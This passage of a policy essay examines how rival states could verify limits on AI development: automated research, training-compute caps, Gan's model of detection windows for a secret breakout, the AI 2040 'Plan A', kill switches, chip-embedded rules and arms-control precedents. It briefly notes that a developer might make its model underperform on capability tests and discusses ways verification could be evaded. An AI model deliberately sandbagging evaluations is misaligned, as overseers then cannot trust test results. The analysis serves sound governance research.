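Automated researchers run on inference compute, so A could use them to improve its algorithms without a forbidden training run. IFP, a US think tank, describes a 2026 test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

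It is less clear whether this has made AI as a whole improve faster. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend, but a single model isn't enough to establish a new trend.

Tadepalli asks whether automated research could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. In his model, two things have to improve quickly enough. AI has to take over more kinds of research task, or the work left to humans will hold everything up. It also has to produce more research from each unit of compute, or a fixed stock of chips will support too few automated researchers. He measures the second condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort:

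0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A result above 1 means each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to keep progress accelerating. The efficiency figure combines estimates for training and inference. His corresponding result for the spread of AI to new tasks is 3.45.

Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments. A training limit might restrict those experiments. Even so, B can't assume that stopping A's large training runs would stop A's progress. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict research as well to restrain AI for more than a few months.

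### Whether the frontier stays visible

One reply is that better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute, so B can still identify the most capable developers by their data centres. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that companies' spending on better models had risen faster than costs had fallen. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in training compute drives most progress at the frontier, while technical improvements matter most below it.

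Algorithms that work better in large runs would increase the leaders' advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that has the same effect as doubling the compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplying it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Aarne and Petrie expect that small amounts of unregistered compute would probably not prevent a verification system from governing the most powerful models.

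This is a good reply if B fears falling behind. If A has ten times B's compute and both use the same algorithms, A will probably stay ahead however efficient those algorithms become, and B can see the difference in chips.

The reply is much weaker if B fears an absolute capability, such as helping a small group make a biological weapon. If the first model that can do this takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, then at the tenfold rate 10²⁴ would be enough three years later. More capable models elsewhere might help B defend itself, but they wouldn't make the older capability harmless. The best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Watching the frontier might therefore give B about a year's warning before a capability spreads widely.

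A shared training limit would also weaken the reply for relative fears. Rivals can tell who is at the frontier because the leaders train with more compute than everyone else, which the limit would prevent. If A and B both stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, the difference between their models will come from algorithms, data and post-training, none of which B can measure from outside. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, so B couldn't assume that A's methods were no better than its own.

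### Claims that could replace a training limit

A and B could verify something else instead. The table compares five claims that A might make, assuming that B can confirm each one.

| A's claim | What it would reassure B about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These chips do only inference | A isn't training a new model on them | Longer computation and automated research |
| Research gets at most a set share of our compute | A is using most of its compute for something other than improving its models | The total amount, and how much research each chip produces |
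| We have no more than a set amount of compute | A can't gain a large lead through scale | What the chips do, and better algorithms |
| New models wait before they assist research | A isn't immediately using each model to build the next | Research by people and older models |
| Our models failed tests for a dangerous capability | The tested models probably can't do what B fears | Untested abilities, later changes and hidden models |

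A claim that chips do only inference would have reassured a rival more when models mainly answered users' questions. Now the same chips could run automated researchers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The rival would also need to know which jobs the models were doing.

Limiting the share of compute used for research deals with this more directly. It also fits IFP's idea of pacing, which would move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. But if inference keeps getting 3.2 times more efficient each year, A could halve the compute for its automated researchers and recover the lost output in about seven months. A and B would also have to agree on what counts as research, since an agent that improves a customer's software may use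 the same skills to improve A's training code.

Total compute is the easiest of these to explain to a suspicious government, because it doesn't depend on how A classifies its work. It is most useful when B fears being outnumbered, for example in automated researchers or military AI systems. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware, so a fixed number of chips would still become more powerful every year.

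A waiting period limits how often a new model can speed up the work on its successor. With a 90-day wait, A could start using no more than about four new models a year for research, even if it could train each one instantly. With the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted, the limit would be 26. The wait doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. B would also have to check what A used each model for.

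Capability tests come closest to measuring what B fears, and they don't become outdated when training gets cheaper. Barnett doubts that they can support clear limits yet, because benchmarks often miss important abilities and researchers can't easily translate a score into a level of risk. A model that fails a test may pass it with more computation or a little fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. A would also have a reason to make its model do badly, and an honest result could show B how close the two rivals were.

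Tests also happen only after A has trained the model. If the model turns out to be dangerous, B has no reliable way to confirm that A has deleted every copy, since the weights of the best downloadable models occupy only about a terabyte. Training limits can prevent some dangerous models from existing, which is a good reason to keep the limits even if A and B have to lower them regularly.

The right claims depend on which danger the rivals fear most. If they fear a particular capability, they could combine a falling training limit with tests of the models that limit still permits. If they fear automated research, they would probably need both a cap on research compute and a waiting period before new models can be used for research. With only the cap, a rival could use each new model immediately to develop its successor, and with only the waiting period, it could run older models for research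 on every chip it has.

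## Whether a breakout would be caught in time to respond

Whatever A and B agree to verify, they need the result in time to act on it. Suppose B secretly resumes forbidden work and needs seven months to overtake A. If inspectors find out in month 4, A has three months to respond, but by month 8 B is already ahead. The response window runs from the start of a breakout until a response would no longer help. Researchers who have studied the same proposed agreement estimate this window at anywhere from a few months to more than a decade.

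### Plan A

The agreement, called Plan A, comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

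Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained its four principles in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The countries would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. They would publish what happens in their research data centres but keep customers' use of AI private. They would let companies in other countries catch up with the leaders. They would also make the progress reversible, so that if the deal failed, neither side could race with the computers it had built in the meantime.

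Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, says the response window could be so long because China could hide too few chips for a quick breakout. AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would move these chips to sites that the other could audit, and all new chips would go there too. If China hid the remaining 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage with them.

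That estimate is for a small hidden project trying to build something far beyond existing AI. A follower might gain an advantage much sooner just by overtaking a leader that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models this possibility and offers the result as a test for Plan A and similar agreements.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In Gan's main example, country A is six months ahead of country B, and they agree to pause for 36 months. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control, meaning the power that comes with leading in AI, at 4. They split control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

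| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It alone advances (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone pauses (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

Inspectors discover secret work at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window lasts w months, the chance that they discover a breakout within it is

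d = 1 − e^(−mw)

where e is about 2.718. After a discovery in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. By the same reasoning as in the simple detection threshold, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.032 per month, or about one finding every 31 months. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, but that is enough to deter a breakout.

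The countries must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. A pause is worth C − R = 1.5 more to each country than a race, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m. Neither country will therefore accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. At the start of the pause, any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 would deter cheating and still leave both countries better off than in a race.

Monitoring at the lower rate would remove the incentive to break out, even though a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A country's expected payoff from breaking out would be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as from complying.

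That leaves A at risk if it has misjudged B. If B values a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, inspectors have to catch half of all breakouts to deter it. A system designed to catch 32% would not deter B and would probably miss the breakout. Catching half would take an m of 0.058, slightly more than either country would accept.

A government might also want to limit the chance that a breakout succeeds, for example to 10%. That would take an m of 0.19 and cost 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from the pause on monitoring, they would catch only 49% of breakouts.

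### Why the window gets shorter

In Gan's example, B starts six months behind A but needs 12 months to catch up while A is paused. At first, 81% of B's progress comes from ideas that spread from A. As the gap closes, B has less to learn from A and depends more on its own research.

Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The gap between A's and B's AI stays the same while both comply, but a breakout that starts later in the pause uses more chips and so takes less time.

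| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Below the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches the limit in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If compute doubled every three months, the cost would reach the limit in month 10.9.

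An agreement therefore can't rely on one fixed standard for detection. Inspectors who always found a breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, because B could then overtake A in 8.6 months.

The next table shows the last month in which the countries would still support the agreement. The response delay is the time A needs to restart its programme after a finding.

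| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 at the start. The figure of 31.8, for monitoring at half the cost, has a different explanation from the others. The countries would still be willing to pay in that month, but the pause would be due to end before B could catch up. A would resume work on schedule, so B would no longer have time for this kind of breakout.

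At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A could respond faster if it kept its researchers together and a training run ready to start, but B might see these preparations as a sign that A was planning its own breakout.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far longer than 18.9 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plan, because Gan's follower secretly runs its normal research programme with a growing supply of chips. If Plan A's audits worked, B would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. By Gan's square-root rule, 1.5% of its chips would give it about 12% of its normal research speed, not counting what it learned from A. B would therefore progress more slowly than Gan's follower, though better algorithms would still speed it up.

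In Gan's model, the window keeps shrinking towards zero as long as compute grows, which is a harder problem for a pause with no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a pause, halting work on superintelligence until it is safe to continue. Such a halt would probably need to limit the number of chips as well as how they are used.

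### Rivals who are nearly equal

A's lead gives it time to respond to a breakout, because B has to close the gap first. If B has as much compute as A but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring a breakout then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

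If the two sides are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long an agreement could last then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, an agreement could never start. If a decisive lead took 12 months of progress, the agreement could last until month 12.4, and if it took 18, until month 22.8. People who think a small lead would settle the contest should therefore be the most doubtful about a pause between equals.

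Plan A aims for other countries to catch up so that nobody can dominate. But if they caught up, each side would have less time to respond to a breakout by the other.

A large lead can also make B more likely to cheat. If A expected to win 55% of the control in an open race, instead of half, B would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would end in month 10.8. At 60%, it would end in month 2.9. Gan treats the size of the lead and the share of control as separate inputs, but a bigger lead would probably raise A's share, so it would increase B's temptation to cheat as well as giving A more time.

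The countries could extend the agreement by making the pause worth more to both. Gan considers requiring B to do as much safety research as A, with inspectors checking compliance. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%, which in the example lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive by comparison, and both countries would be willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The countries would still benefit if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27%.

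### When A would really restart

All these results assume that A will resume racing if it catches B racing. In the example, A does so because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race rose from 40% to more than 53%, with everything else the same, A would rather let B win. The game would then be Chicken, and better monitoring wouldn't deter B.

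The risks in Gan's simulations are well above that. A race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a pause that lasts the full 36 months. At these odds, A's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries would support an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so they would have to get through the first six months without a threat that either could rely on.

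A safer race creates the opposite problem. When Gan sets the risk of full-speed development at 25% instead of 75%, A's threat is believable from the start. But the pause is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for it almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much.

Danger can also discourage B from breaking out, so it doesn't always undermine deterrence. With the payoffs in the example, B wouldn't want to break out if advancing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. A's threat is therefore least useful when B thinks it can advance safely alone but both sides think a race between them would be a disaster. This depends on B's own view of the danger, so an overconfident B would be tempted even if its project was very risky.

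### What the model leaves out

Gan's dates illustrate how the window works and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence to guide them, and also chose the cost of monitoring. The rate of AI progress and the 75% risk at full speed come from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

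The model omits some problems, which makes an agreement look easier than it would be. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, so an honest country never sets off a race by accident. Monitoring uses resources but reveals no secrets. If inspections also exposed weaknesses, as Coe and Vaynman fear, the countries would accept less monitoring and the agreement would end sooner.

Other simplifications make cheating look harder to deter. The model covers a single review period, in which each country decides once and can't abandon a breakout after starting it. Governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

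The model also makes the large assumption that B wins as soon as it overtakes the paused A. In Gan's simulation, if B breaks out at the start and A waits the full 36 months, A still reaches the next major milestone first, in month 39.6. B's temporary lead matters only if B can use it before A recovers, for example in a cyberattack on A. If it can't, A has much longer to respond than the model implies.

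### Other ways to respond

A could respond with sanctions instead of racing, but cutting off B's chip supply would probably work too slowly, because B would keep the chips it already has and needs only months to catch up. In Gan's simulations, B catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of B's research capacity at the start of a pause adds 1.3 months to that, while halving the rate at which ideas spread from A to B adds 2.9. Better security at A's laboratories might therefore delay B more than an embargo would.

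Sabotage could be a faster response. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal modelled on nuclear deterrence, each power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner a decisive advantage. Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants the United States to gather more intelligence on foreign AI projects and develop offensive cyber capabilities, so that it can deter rivals from high-risk development.

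Sabotage has an advantage over racing when both sides fear a race, because it can stop B's project without adding a second dangerous one. It can also hurt B more than racing would, so inspectors need to catch a smaller share of breakouts. But A has to find the data centre first, and attacking it might start a war.

Under Plan A, the countries would agree on this kind of response in advance to make it less dangerous. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build the centres abroad, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo suggests the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. He worries that if a deal failed after several years, both sides would resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Destroying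 the new data centres would leave both sides with roughly as much compute as they had before the deal.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that governments would accept this. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would more likely consist of judgements by experts who disagreed with one another. A country might also use the switches for another purpose. China, for instance, could decide that it would gain if both sides lost their AI chips, because its economy depended less on them than America's did.

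The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling smaller disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. The reply is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement, but the threat of destruction would still be of little use against a minor or doubtful violation, because B would know that A would hesitate to wreck both countries' data centres.

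According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, AI 2040's own analysis gives such a deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### Checks that can collapse and rules that can be broken

A and B could avoid some of these decisions by building the limit into their chips. Aarne and Petrie still expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases, because it leaves the honest side free to respond.

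The same freedom lets a verification-only agreement collapse very quickly. Both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, and either can switch them to forbidden work the day the agreement ends. The race that follows could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement stopped. Fear of such a race might keep both countries in the agreement, but if A feared it too much, A would ignore B's cheating to avoid starting one.

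Rules built into the chips would prevent a sudden collapse of the agreement. A chip might be designed to block training of any model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests, and to install new rules only if all or most member states had signed them cryptographically. No government could then lift the restrictions on its chips by announcing that it was leaving. A country with its own chip industry could start making unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give the other members warning.

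The danger is that one side breaks the rules while they still bind everyone else. Suppose B finds a software flaw that unlocks millions of its chips at once. A and the other members write a fix, but the chips won't accept it without B's signature, and B refuses to sign. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might lead important states to reject such an agreement.

Making the rules easier to change creates a risk of capture. With three member blocs and a two-thirds majority, any two could impose rules on the third. If the chips needed regular renewals to keep running, two blocs could also threaten to withhold renewals unless the third made concessions. Letting each bloc renew its own chips would remove that threat, but a bloc could then secretly renew its chips under an older, looser set of rules after agreeing to a stricter one. If chips needed an operating licence, governments could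 also switch off the computers of people or companies they disliked.

Designers could guarantee that small groups of chips may always run any program, which would protect ordinary users. They could also specify that the rules can only be loosened, so that nobody would have to fear harsher ones later. But such an agreement would have to start very strict, and its members couldn't tighten it if better algorithms made small training runs dangerous.

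Many rules are also hard to write as software, because the harm often depends on how someone uses a result, not on the computation that produced it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest having chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and having inspectors check the safety tests of other powerful models. Operating licences would also help if B claimed to have lost a shipment of chips, because the members could refuse to renew those chips' licences, and the chips would stop working wherever they were. Older chips without this feature would keep running, so inspectors would still have to find them.

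## What verification did in past arms control

Governments have not yet tried any of these arrangements for AI, but they have been checking one another's weapons for more than half a century. Some treaties put inspectors at the gates of missile factories, while others had no inspectors. Nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without verification, so the best available way to judge its effect is to ask what each government would probably have done if nobody had been checking, and what happened when somebody found a violation.

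### Nuclear test bans

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both governments thought some inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use their visits to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

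Opponents of a full test ban could always find another reason to doubt that it could be verified. For example, a country might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed suitable rock and a skilful cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the excavation would be and what the cheat would risk if caught.

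The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five inspections might not have been enough to reach an agreement. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and each side could check compliance with its own instruments, without admitting inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear, prominent case of a country breaking a test ban. The main possible exception is a suspected explosion in 1979, for which the evidence is mixed.

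This good record doesn't prove that monitoring deterred cheating, since both countries could still develop weapons by testing them underground. But what they could monitor did influence what they banned. Without instruments that could detect other tests from a distance, they might not have agreed even to the partial ban.

The Group of Scientific Experts, an international technical body, then spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, the problem that had troubled the 1963 talks. Negotiators used its ideas in the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system is designed to have about 300 stations that detect radioactive particles and waves travelling through the ground, sea and air. The treaty would also allow on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved, but it has never entered into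 force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

Daley, who wants the United States and China to test monitoring tools together, cites the Group's work as evidence that joint tests can come before a treaty. Joint tests don't guarantee a treaty, though, and the end of the Cold War may have done more than better seismology to make the 1996 treaty possible. The stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests but did not prevent them.

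### Missiles

The United States signed a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, on missiles and long-range nuclear weapons. The verification rules in these agreements varied widely.

| Agreement | Signed | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | Satellites and other national intelligence, with no inspections |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Exchanges of data, on-site inspections and permanent monitors outside a few factories |
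| START I | 1991 | Similar methods, extended to long-range weapons |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | No methods of its own |
| New START | 2010 | Exchanges of data and simpler inspections, with no permanent monitors |

The Moscow Treaty is the best example of an agreement that inspections would hardly have affected. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance after START I and its inspections ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because keeping more weapons would cost too much. The treaty's limits also officially applied for only one day. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who called the treaty "domestic political theater".

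The INF Treaty required much more, because the United States and the Soviet Union had to give up weapons they already had. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors mostly counted and measured items at declared sites, while each side used satellites and spies to look for hidden missiles. A country developing a new missile of this kind would also have to flight-test it, and the other side could track the flight.

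Inspections probably helped to make the treaty possible, even if the Soviet Union would have kept its promises without them. The United States had begun by asking for inspections anywhere at any time, and it probably would not have accepted a complete ban that it could check only from space. Moscow had rejected inspectors during the SALT I talks for fear of espionage, so its acceptance of them in 1987 reflected a change in politics as much as in technology. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reassure the West and might have removed some missiles without inspections.

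In 2014, 26 years after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, and gives most of the credit to national intelligence rather than inspectors. That conclusion is uncertain because an accusation may come long after cheating starts.

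After detecting Russia's violation, the United States responded by leaving the INF Treaty in 2019, about five years after it publicly accused Russia. It was then free to build the same kind of missile, so Russia lost the benefit of American restraint. Iklé thought this kind of response was too weak to deter cheating.

START I allowed either side to suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither would accept rules that made those forces easier to destroy. This was a weakness, because the countries would have had the least information when they were most afraid of each other. An AI agreement might need a similar exception if inspections exposed data centres to attack.

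### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent international system for checking compliance. Daley explains part of the difficulty with the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The building around it may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Governments tried and failed to negotiate a verification protocol, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls.

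Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it created no standing body of inspectors. A country that never wanted biological weapons gave up very little by joining, and one that did want them could join and continue its program in secret. Other countries therefore can't infer much from membership about what a country is doing. They may learn of a violation from spies or defectors, but there are no standing inspectors to test the accusation. The accused government can deny it, and countries that would prefer not to respond have an excuse to wait.

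### Inspecting nuclear materials

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers better evidence that inspections affect behaviour. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. According to Baker, no country had tried in about 50 years to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard inspection agreement.

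Yet seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the standard inspections did not find. Iraq put parts of its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other countries discovered how close Iraq had come to building a bomb only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War.

Inspections probably pushed cheating from declared sites to hidden ones. This is what one would expect if these governments thought inspectors would notice missing material, though they may have had other reasons to hide their work, such as fear of an airstrike. Hiding also slowed them down, because a secret programme has to build its own facilities. A country that broke an AI agreement would have similar reasons to buy undeclared chips rather than misuse its declared ones.

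The negotiators had known that inspectors would not search for secret sites. According to historians of the system, the negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites, that most countries lacked the skill to build them, and that governments would not let inspectors roam freely. The IAEA also lacked good ways to look for them. After the discoveries in Iraq, dozens of governments accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

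Even with these powers, inspectors can take a long time to be certain. In 2021 the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear activity. Most of those countries probably had nothing to hide. If AI inspectors took a year to assess a country, most of the time available to respond to a violation could pass before they confirmed it.

The first inspections in North Korea, in the early 1990s, showed that the country had processed more plutonium, a material used in nuclear weapons, than it had declared. Other governments responded with years of diplomacy, including an agreement between North Korea and the United States, but the diplomacy failed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons several years later.

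It would probably have sought the weapons whether or not anyone inspected its plants. The inspections gave other governments a warning, perhaps sooner than they would otherwise have had one, but those governments found no acceptable response that was strong enough to stop the programme. In Syria, by contrast, Israel had good intelligence and bombed a suspected reactor without waiting for the inspectors, at the risk of starting a war. The IAEA concluded only several years later that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

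In the Iran nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and IAEA inspectors monitored the programme with the stronger powers of the Additional Protocol. The United States, one of the countries that had demanded the limits, left the deal in 2018. Iran continued to apply the protocol for several years afterwards, but it openly expanded its nuclear work.

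The inspectors had the same powers as before, so those powers alone could not have held Iran back. The promised benefits had mattered too. Inspections still produced useful information. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites, at least some of which other countries had told them about, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Baker notes that it was unclear how long the activity had gone undetected.

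About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never tried to build one, and inspections are only one reason. *The IAEA Solution* describes the treaty as an exchange in which countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. The paper also cites promises of protection from nuclear-armed allies as a reason for restraint. Such benefits raise the value of restraint (C), while inspections lower the chance that cheating succeeds. The treaty's record combines both effects, so it can't show how well inspections would work by themselves.

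### Promises compared with habits

Political scientists have used a much larger set of cases to try to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons countries had for joining it. Their main example is Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept it promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as payments for imports. Members choose when to accept it and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The IMF does not directly reward them for accepting or punish them for refusing.

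In a 2000 study, Beth Simmons examined up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for other countries. Economic differences explained some of that gap. After accounting for them, Simmons found that accepting the rule made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

The countries that accepted the IMF's rule might have behaved differently even without it, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised about compliance. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to accept the rule only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Signing may therefore have identified governments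 that had already changed their policies.

Von Stein could not measure everything that might lead a government both to sign and to comply, such as a sincere belief in open markets. Her model therefore estimated the decision to sign together with later behaviour, and used the link between them to account for these unmeasured influences. In this model, accepting the rule made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, but had almost no effect after that. She concluded that the rule worked mainly as a screen, because qualifying was hard enough to keep out countries that would not comply.

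In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. A government that plans to sign may change its policies early so that it can keep its promise. If so, the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. Von Stein had considered this explanation but thought it less likely, partly because future signatories used fewer restrictions than other countries even long before they signed.

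Simmons and Hopkins also objected to von Stein's statistics. When they reran the model without its correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each handled the time since a country's last restriction.

They then paired signatories with countries that had similar economies and similar past restrictions but had not signed. They found suitable partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments. That estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1 points). Pairing countries on measured traits also can't remove differences that nobody measured.

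A later analysis supported parts of both arguments. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) allowed for hidden influences while making weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points among signatories, and that the effect lasted about a decade. They estimated that signing would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points among nonsignatories. In their view, this difference shows screening, because the nonsignatories would have had to change more.

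The dispute gives some reason to think that treaties can change behaviour a little even when countries choose whether to join. But it is weak evidence about weapons treaties, because the studies test the effect of making a promise and don't test whether being able to check it matters. Other countries don't need inspectors to discover a currency violation, since importers notice quickly when a government stops them from buying foreign currency.

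The stakes also differ. A country that keeps its payments open while its neighbour restricts them may lose some trade, but its payoff from restraining alone (S) is far better than that of a country whose rival secretly builds a decisive weapon. A government may also keep an economic promise to preserve its reputation with investors, but that reputation might matter little if breaking an AI agreement offered lasting military dominance.

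Von Stein's method of looking at how countries behaved in the years before they signed is more useful for AI than the numbers. A researcher could study training runs and chip purchases in the same way.

### How much of the nuclear experience applies to AI

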